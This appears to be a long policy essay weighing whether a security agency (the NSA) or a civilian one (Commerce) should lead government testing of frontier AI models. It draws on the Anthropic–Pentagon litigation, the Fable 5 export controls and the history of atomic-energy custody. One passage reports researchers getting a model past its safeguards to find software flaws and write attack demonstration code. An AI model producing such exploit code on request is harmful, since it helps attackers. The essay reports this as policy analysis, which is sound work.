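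In the early rulings, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The appeals judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

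On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly access a model after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin noted that officials were discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from someone else.

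On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

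| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act, according to the court? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

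The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagree about the government's motive, but both accounts support the critics' worry about leverage. On Lin's account, the department used a security power to punish a supplier for speaking out, while on the majority's account it lawfully excluded a supplier for refusing its terms. The majority's view could matter more to other developers, because a company that says nothing in public could still be excluded for refusing the department's terms.

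Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. She thought Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. CCIA, an industry group that had backed Anthropic in court, also criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. The majority's reasoning could even apply to a developer that trains its models to refuse certain orders, since the court treated training as a way of controlling what the department's software will do.

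On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and for now the designation under the 2018 law stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

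### The Pentagon's case

The department's position is stronger than its public language suggested. Michael testified that in December Anthropic had proposed letting the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no commander would want to phone a supplier during an operation. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On that view, Anthropic was insisting on control over things the department did not intend to do.

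The America First Policy Institute supports the administration. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates real uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Lin's finding that the department could buy elsewhere addresses much of this concern. A buyer that needs a supplier to accept all lawful uses can refuse to sign. Most buyers have no other remedy, but the department also tried to stop the supplier from selling to other companies.

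Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic is stronger evidence about government buying than about AI oversight. He made his threats more than three months before the June order, using procurement powers unrelated to model testing. He would have had those powers even if Commerce had led the testing, and Commerce has strong leverage of its own through export controls. Nobody has reported the NSA's director using the "covered" label to influence a contract, and NSA staff kept working with Anthropic while Hegseth was trying to expel it.

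However, the June order gave the same department another way to pressure developers, because Hegseth supervises the official who judges the models. In the earlier example, a developer would accept an unwelcome term if it saw more than a 25% chance of retaliation against its next release. After February 2026, developers had reason to raise their estimate of that chance.

### Breaking codes and protecting them

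The NSA's two missions, breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones, can conflict. The main argument for keeping them together is that the people who do each kind of work learn from the other. But when the agency finds a flaw in widely used software, the same director has to choose between keeping it secret to use for spying and getting it fixed.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and later withdrew, is an example of the choice going badly. The generator used two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it multiplied *P* by a secret number to get its next secret number, then multiplied *Q* by that new number to get its output. Someone who chose the points could know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The output looked random to anyone without *d*, but it revealed nearly all of its point on the curve, leaving about 65,000 possibilities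 to try. Someone who knew *d* could multiply the right point by it to get the generator's next secret number, and then predict all its later output.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted a $10 million contract from the NSA to make the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software kit. The sum was more than a third of what the RSA division involved had earned in the previous year. RSA denied knowing of any weakness. The NSA was both the government's security adviser on a public standard and a paying customer with an interest in the weaker option. In 2015 Juniper Networks found that intruders had altered its firewall software, which used the same generator. They had replaced one of the generator's constants with their own, so they could read traffic that customers believed was private.

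The review group that Obama appointed in 2013 recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department, and said the government should not undermine encryption standards. The administration did not make the split, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates, partly so that each could learn from the other. In 2019 it set up a new cybersecurity directorate, which answers to the same director as the spying side.

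The NSA's record on disclosing software flaws is mixed. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned the company only after losing control of the hacking tool built on it. Hackers published the tool in April 2017, and the next month attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. In January 2020, the agency found a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates and reported it to Microsoft instead of exploiting it.

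An agency with a frontier model that finds flaws quickly will have to choose far more often whether to report a flaw or keep it. The NSA has already tried Mythos on Microsoft's software, and it faces that choice with each flaw it finds there. Delaying a model's wider release would leave more of those flaws unrepaired. No one has reported such a delay, and the order limits the room for one by allowing at most 30 days before the trusted partners get a model. The critics' worry that the agency will hoard flaws therefore rests on its motive and history, with no case yet from AI testing.

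### A tester inside the buyer

The Pentagon has some experience separating the people who want a weapon from those who judge it. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because members suspected the armed services of going easy on weapons they wanted. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The services still run the tests, but the office approves their plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported on whether it works in realistic conditions.

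The Pentagon's operational testing office found in 1985 that the army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did not adequately protect troops in simulated combat, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. Full production of the F-35 fighter was delayed until March 2024, largely because the office still needed results from simulated combat. So a department that buys weapons can house an office that reports unwelcome test results, provided the office has its own legal standing and can report directly to Congress.

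Those protections did not stop Hegseth from cutting the office from 94 people to about 45 in May 2025, which he justified by saying that some of its work was redundant. The Brennan Center points out that the office oversees much of the testing of weapons that use AI, and doubts that the Pentagon can now follow its own rules on autonomous weapons. The law still requires the reports, but fewer people can check what goes into them. The NSA's director has weaker protection as a judge of AI models. He answers to the defense secretary, runs an agency that uses the models, and has no duty under the June order to report his findings to Congress.

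### Buyers want models that work

Nguyen's defence of NSPM-11 rests partly on the buyer's own interest. Agencies that rely on a model need it to do what commanders intend, cope with unexpected conditions and shut down when it goes wrong, so they will want to test it before use and monitor it afterwards. They also know the conditions it will face better than a standards agency does. In 2025, for example, the army found a problem with a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril because, as the customer, it had to use the system. It warned that the system was a "black box" that made it impossible to tell whether unauthorised users could get at its data.

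This reply is strong for failures that hurt the buyer but much weaker for harm to other people. The NSA wants a hacking model that works perfectly, but a hospital has reason to fear the same model if criminals get hold of it, and reliability makes it more dangerous. The June order concerns harm to other people.

Buyers can also want to use a product before it is ready. In 2024 the military's Maven system reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, but the Pentagon kept expanding its use. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic warned that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon still insisted on a contract that would permit that use. Although the Pentagon may never have meant to use Claude that way, its insistence does not suggest that buyers are always more cautious than suppliers.

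Buyers' knowledge is valuable to any overseer, and an agency can share it without making the final decision. NSA experts shared theirs on NIST's taskforce before the June order gave the NSA director a decision of his own.

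## The reply that civilian agencies can be captured too

The NSA's own missions give it a conflict of interest, so critics would rather leave the final judgment to an agency that has no use for a hacking model. Supporters of putting a security agency in charge reply that a civilian agency's decisions can also be swayed by the companies it oversees or the politicians above it. They can point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the administration reportedly told Commerce's own testing centre to stop publishing its reports. Nobody has reported that the NSA's director made any of these decisions.

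### Telling capture from agreement

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of industry capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit, often to keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, a civilian agency that had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

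Firms get their way because each has far more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $500 million a year to each of four AI developers and costs 340 million Americans $10 each. The developers gain $2 billion and the public loses $3.4 billion, so the country loses $1.4 billion overall. But each developer has a $500 million incentive to lobby for the rule, while hardly anyone writes to Congress over $10.

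In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars have been too quick to find capture. An agency may do what firms want because the firms made a good argument. Carpenter and Moss ask for an account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Few accusations of capture meet all three requirements.

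The same test works for political capture, with officeholders in place of the industry, but it is harder to tell serving the public interest from obeying them. Voters elect a president partly to direct the agencies, and an agency that follows a lawful policy it dislikes is doing its job. Officeholders capture an agency when they use its decisions to serve themselves, for example by punishing a critic or rewarding a donor.

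### What a president can do to any agency

Presidents choose agencies' heads, propose their budgets, review their draft rules and dismiss officials who resist. The commerce secretary and the NSA's director both serve at the president's pleasure. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from the NSA post in April 2025.

For 90 years Congress could limit this control. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court let Congress create commissions whose members the president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was the model for these commissions. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members without alleging misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

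On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six justices held that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it. They overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, also disputed that independence produces neutral experts, arguing that officials free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress.

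The ruling weakened the most obvious alternative to both departments, a commission that no president could control, though it did not change Commerce's position. A commission that could block a model's release would almost certainly be exercising executive power, but one that only tested models and published the results might not be, since the Court left open how far executive power extends. Congress may therefore be able to protect the leaders of an AI testing body from dismissal only if the body cannot make binding decisions. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

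The Brennan Center had written 13 days earlier that only Congress could establish an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Congress could still require a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that gives the minority party's members a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But a president who wanted no oversight could then dismiss members until too few remained to make decisions, as happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

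### Commerce and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release.

Commerce's letter of 12 June barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from both models. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the letter. They had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration. If that is right,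 a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same things with a Chinese model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Commerce did not publish its evidence. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government's side comes mostly from an anonymous White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

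Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

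The letter's legal basis was thin. It cited a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet Commerce applied it to foreigners everywhere. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user gets answers but not the model's weights or code. Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories copy American models by training their own on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about.

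On paper, Commerce had fewer internal checks on its decision than the NSA does. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, the June order requires the NSA's director to at least consult other officials.

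Commerce also got a lot in return for lifting the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside their testers, and threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work, but the commitments include much of the privileged access critics fear a security agency would gain. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

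The episode does not look like industry capture. Commerce hurt Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, and Amazon, whose report set off the dispute, is a large investor in the company. Political capture is more plausible, given the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic over contract terms. Some observers suspected retaliation, but the administration's allies denied it, and no one has produced evidence that settles the matter. Lutnick did have something to gain. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), he had reportedly been out of favour at the White House, and the letter restored his standing, with a senior official saying he was "fixing a problem."

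### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to hold GPT-5.6 to a limited preview for 12 days because officials asked it to, though Altman's announcement began with the words "Bad news". The officials did not need even a weak legal theory. Since they apparently issued no order, neither OpenAI nor its customers had anything to challenge.

The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had taken note of what Commerce did to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is likely, but the company may also have found the request reasonable. A short preview for defenders is close to what Anthropic had chosen to do with Mythos in April. Without knowing what officials feared, outsiders can't tell whether the officials protected the public or simply exercised power over a company that couldn't risk refusing.

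The June order gave agencies until 1 August to build the classified benchmark, so the NSA director's "covered" label probably played no part in either episode. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites reports that officials responsible for cybersecurity and technology policy took part in the talks with OpenAI. The White House could apparently delay a major release before the security agencies' new system existed.

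### The testing centre stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would be the obvious civilian agency to lead AI oversight. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His past job there is a fair concern, since he would have judged Anthropic's models. But the administration had reason to consider this before appointing him, and removing him so quickly showed the staff how little protection the director had.

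In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro the month before. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, protested that such reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let the reports continue.

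Defenders of a security lead can cite the halt as evidence that one instruction from above was enough to remove a civilian tester's main advantage, its openness. Critics can reply that the instruction came because security agencies were taking over the work. If the pause had been only a matter of carrying out the order, it should have ended after the White House finished its framework in August. But in November an Associated Press report on ABC News said that the centre had stopped publishing and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre prominence and money, which it badly needs, but it would also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that embarrassed the White House.

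### Industry's influence

The change that most looks like industry capture is the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who reportedly talked Trump out of the first version of the order, had left his White House post in March and joined the president's science advisory council.

Policy clearly moved towards what many companies wanted, and Sacks acted deliberately. The rest of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is harder to meet. Ninety days would give testers more time but would also keep a useful tool from defenders for longer, so it is unclear which period served the public better. No one has shown that a developer sent Sacks, and he may have believed what he told the president. The Brennan Center says some developers gave large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions, which makes it reasonable to suspect capture but does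 not prove it.

Sacks also bypassed the agencies by going to the president. In response, Trump weakened an order that gave the deciding judgment to the NSA. Putting a security agency in charge therefore offers little protection against lobbying in the Oval Office. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

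Commerce is still more exposed to industry than the NSA. Its mission includes helping American companies sell abroad, and it plays a part in a programme to export American AI. It would therefore promote the companies it judged, a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The testing centre's budget is also too small for it to run large models freely, and Anthropic has offered a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. Testers who use a developer's computers may find it awkward to fail that developer's model. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Stigler would have asked whether OpenAI expected a favour in return, though a company that must undergo testing also benefits when the testers are competent.

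The NSA also has ties to AI developers, beyond the Pentagon's purchases from them. Paul Nakasone, who ran the agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June.

### Civilian agencies and their files

Civilian agencies can also spy on people inside the United States, as the FBI did with COINTELPRO. They hold tax returns, benefit records and immigration files that identify people by name and address, while the NSA's files on Americans are mostly a by-product of watching foreigners. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other.

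The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) soon agreed to help ICE find people it wanted to deport. Congress had tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, after the Nixon administration tried to use them against its enemies. The acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, decided to resign over the agreement in April 2025. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. A federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing in November after finding that the IRS had probably broken the law.

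AI tools make such records more useful. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a system that the software company Palantir built for ICE. It maps possible deportation targets and uses sources that include the federal health department to estimate how likely each address is to be current. The State Department, also a civilian agency, reportedly used AI in 2025 to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

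None of this required a frontier model or any role in testing one. These cases show that knowing an agency is civilian does little to predict whether it will watch people. The targets were mainly immigrants, who have fewer protections than citizens, but a tax file or an address database can later be used for other purposes.

In 2021, Republican staff on a Senate committee found that the Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service, a small security unit, had searched employees' offices at night, singled out staff of Chinese descent, and looked into members of the public who criticised the census on social media. The department disbanded the unit that year.

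Commerce also contains the Census Bureau, which by law must keep individuals' answers confidential. Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and historians have shown that in 1943 the bureau gave the government names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. The bureau had already supplied neighbourhood figures that helped the Army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Census answers are less revealing than intercepted messages, but they cover nearly everyone.

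### What a civilian lead would still change

| | NSA in the lead | Commerce in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Threshold is classified; a 1959 law shields the agency's records | Can publish methods and results, unless the White House stops it |
| Operational use of the model | Hacks foreign networks | Runs no hacking operations, but could pass a model on |
| Data on Americans | Intercepted messages and purchased data | Census answers and business records |
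| Exposure to industry | Tied to suppliers its department buys from | Promotes the companies it would judge |
| Court review | Label may have no legal effect to challenge | Orders are open to challenge, but on narrow grounds |

The clearest difference is that a civilian agency has less use for the dangerous abilities it finds in a model. If a Commerce tester finds that a model can break into a telephone network, the department has no team that wants to use it for that. Officials could give the model to the NSA, but more people would have to agree, and the transfer would leave records in two departments. The difference is smaller for spying on Americans, because the NSA can already run purchased models on the messages it holds.

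Commerce is also less secretive than the NSA, though the difference is smaller than critics assume. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the testing framework obtained 132 pages from the government in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the disclosure "very partly" revealing. The White House's cyber office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A similar lawsuit against the NSA would probably obtain even less, since the agency could refuse to confirm that it had such records.

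Civilian status gives only a small advantage in court, because judges have limited power to review export controls. Moloney (2025) argues this about Commerce's restrictions on particular foreign buyers. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control international trade were a "foreign affairs function", a category exempt from some of the usual rules for agencies. Trade lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said judges would ultimately decide whether that claim holds.

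Even so, 11 days after Commerce's letter, a customer sued over Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, argued that the department had gone beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion could point to a legal order and a product it had lost, whereas a company harmed by the NSA's label would first have to show that the label had any effect. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get other developers a quicker and better result than litigation. If they follow that advice, judges will rarely see these orders, whichever agency has the lead.

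### Whether the president matters more than the agency

The events of June support the view that the risk depends on the president rather than the type of agency. The White House decided who led the testing centre and reportedly whether it published, called off an order and then revised it, and could approve OpenAI's launch. In October, Trump put the Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so it puts security and civilian officials under one person's direction (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

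But even if the president matters more, the choice of agency can matter a great deal under a bad president. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful president has a 2% chance of ordering an abuse of AI oversight and a reckless one a 40% chance, and that a security agency would carry out such an order 80% of the time and a civilian one 60% of the time. Choosing the security agency would then raise the chance of abuse from 1.2% to 1.6% under the careful president, and from 24% to 32% under the reckless one.

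| President | Abuse under a security lead | Abuse under a civilian lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
| Reckless | 32% | 24% | 8 points |

The choice of president changes the risk twentyfold, and the choice of agency changes it by a quarter. But Congress can choose the agency directly, whereas voters choose a president every four years for many reasons unrelated to AI. The benefit of choosing the agency well is 20 times as large under the reckless president.

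The weak point in this argument is the 60% compliance figure for the civilian agency. A reckless president would replace civilian officials who resisted, and after *Slaughter* could probably replace a commission's members too. If new appointees raised the agency's compliance to 75%, the risk under a civilian lead would be 30%, and the difference would shrink from eight percentage points to two. The replacement of Burns and the loss of career staff at CISA suggest that a president can change an agency this way within months. A president can also purge the NSA, but would gain less if it already tended to comply.

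Some differences between civilian and security agencies would remain after a change of officials, because they depend on what an agency has and what the law lets it keep secret. A loyalist running Commerce would have no intercepted messages to search and no teams of hackers to direct, and could not use the NSA's exemption from freedom-of-information law. The next president or a new committee chair in Congress would also have an easier time finding out what had happened.

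Those advantages last only as long as Commerce keeps the lead. The plan to move testing officials to the White House, which Reuters relayed in October, would weaken its hold on that role. If a president gave Commerce the lead by executive order, the next president could revoke it by the same means.

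## Atomic energy as a test of civilian control

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the country's nuclear weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. An act of Congress is harder to undo than an executive order, but fifteen years later the armed forces held about 90% of the warheads, even though Congress had never voted to transfer them.

### The fight over the 1946 Act

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill drafted by the War Department. It would have created a part-time commission with a powerful full-time administrator, and serving officers could have held these posts. Truman urged Congress to pass it. According to a site history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, many scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed the bill because it would have kept nuclear research under military control.

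The White House turned against the bill partly because officials worried that it gave the administrator broad authority while severely limiting the president's power to dismiss the administrator or the commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that let the president dismiss commissioners. It reassured people who feared military control, but it also gave the president more control than the War Department's bill did.

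General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, objected to leaving the weapons with civilians, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Time reported that the House wanted one military seat on the commission but gave it up in negotiations with the Senate. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five full-time civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the Manhattan Project's factories, laboratories, nuclear material and bombs. The armed forces got a liaison committee, and a military officer ran the Commission's weapons division. The Act also let the president direct the Commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces. This clause, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, did not require the consent of Congress or the Commission.

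### How the military got the warheads

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody of the atomic stockpile. The armed forces argued that troops needed to know the weapons they would use, and that divided control could cause a failure to act. The Commission's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Truman refused, calling custody of the weapons a proper function of "the civil authorities".

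The scientists' argument did not hold for long. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) reports that by 1950 one storage site had 11 Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the Commission's supervision. An agency that claims to lead because of its expertise, as the NSA does today, loses that claim once another agency learns the work.

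In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies, without nuclear cores, for training. After the Korean War began, he let the military store more of these assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. On 6 April 1951 he called in Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, to discuss transferring a few complete weapons, but he had already decided to approve the transfer.

| Date | President's decision | US stockpile that year |
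|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman refuses to transfer the stockpile | 56 |
| April 1951 | Truman transfers a few complete weapons, which go to Guam | 438 |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower sends cores to match the assemblies on ships and at US-controlled bases | 1,161 |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower approves wider deployment, but the Commission keeps custody of weapons above 600 kilotons | 2,280 |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military all deployed weapons, whatever their size | 12,305 |

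A 600-kiloton weapon was about 40 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Commission's custody of even these weapons became largely nominal, because from 1957 military officers at the bases acted as its custodians.

The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that no single decision ended civilian custody. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, there were about 1,000 bombs, and the Commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, there were about 18,000, and the military held 90% of them. The Commission's own stockpile had grown to about 1,800, but the military had received nearly all the new bombs.

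Wellerstein gives three reasons why civilian custody of nuclear weapons weakened. The Soviet Union had acquired the bomb, so speed mattered more. Later commissioners fought less hard than the first chairman, David Lilienthal. New weapons came with cores sealed inside, which made separate custody impractical, though Wellerstein notes that designers could have chosen differently if civilian custody had been the priority. The Commission itself wrote that any concerted effort to insist on civilian control ended in the spring of 1956. White House aide Samuel Belk forwarded the Commission's paper to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

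Under a policy that Truman approved in 1952, only the president could authorise the military to use the nuclear weapons it held. But in 1956 Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use them to defend the United States against air attack, and in 1957 he extended that permission to other situations. It would have meant little if civilians had still held the bombs. Civilian custody therefore restrained the armed forces for some years by putting another organisation between a commander and a weapon. It hardly restrained the president, who could order the Commission to hand the weapons over.

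This weakens the critics' premise that a civilian lead would be safer, at least if the danger is a president who wants to abuse AI. The Commission's civilian status also didn't limit how many weapons the country built. In 1957 a general told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. The Commission never built that many, but the stockpile grew more than 900-fold between 1947 and 1959.

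### Secrecy in a civilian agency

The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making or using atomic weapons and producing their material. This information was secret from the moment it existed unless the Commission released it. Congress added heavy penalties late in the drafting, and passing on restricted data with intent to harm the country could carry the death penalty. The Act did not provide the openness that many of the scientists who fought for a civilian agency had also wanted.

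The rules even kept soldiers from looking at empty bomb casings without clearance from the Commission. In April 1947, officials gave Truman a report on the stockpile with the number of bombs left blank. Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him in person that there were about 13, none of them assembled.

The Commission also used secrecy to protect itself. That same month, one of its officials told staff to classify documents about experiments on people if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In 1954 the Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The decision excluded its best-known critic from the debate. The Energy Department annulled it in 2022.

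Critics of a security lead are right that secrecy weakens the checks on officials, but the secrecy around atomic energy came from the subject and the statute, not from a military agency. If Congress moved the AI hacking benchmark from the NSA to Commerce, it would probably stay classified. Commerce's greater openness would help most in areas the government had not already made secret.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

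Congress gave itself an unusually strong check on the Commission. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. It handled every bill on atomic energy and had about 20 staff members at a time when the law limited most committees to ten. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department.

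The committee also saw some decisions before they took effect. From 1951 the Commission had to wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country, so that Congress could object. A 1958 law let the two chambers block military nuclear agreements with allies by passing a resolution that the president couldn't veto. Congress could not copy that power for AI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional.

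In 1960 a subcommittee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft that were ready for take-off. It accused the State and Defense departments of not complying with the intent of the law, and recommended fitting the weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from working without a code. Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962. By inspecting the bases, legislators had helped secure a control that still worked after the weapons left civilian hands.

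But the committee mainly restrained officials who wanted to do less. Its members believed in nuclear energy, and some accounts credit them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee's access also left the rest of Congress uninformed. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

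### Whether the bomb enlarged the presidency

In Wills and Myers's *Bomb Power* (2010), a published talk summarising his book of the same name, the historian Garry Wills argues that nuclear weapons transformed the presidency even though a civilian agency controlled them at first. Presidents usually give up their emergency powers after a war, but the Cold War kept the emergency going after 1945. Only the president could order a nuclear strike, because there might be no time to consult anyone else. Protecting and delivering the bomb then required secrecy, security clearances, surveillance and bases around the world.

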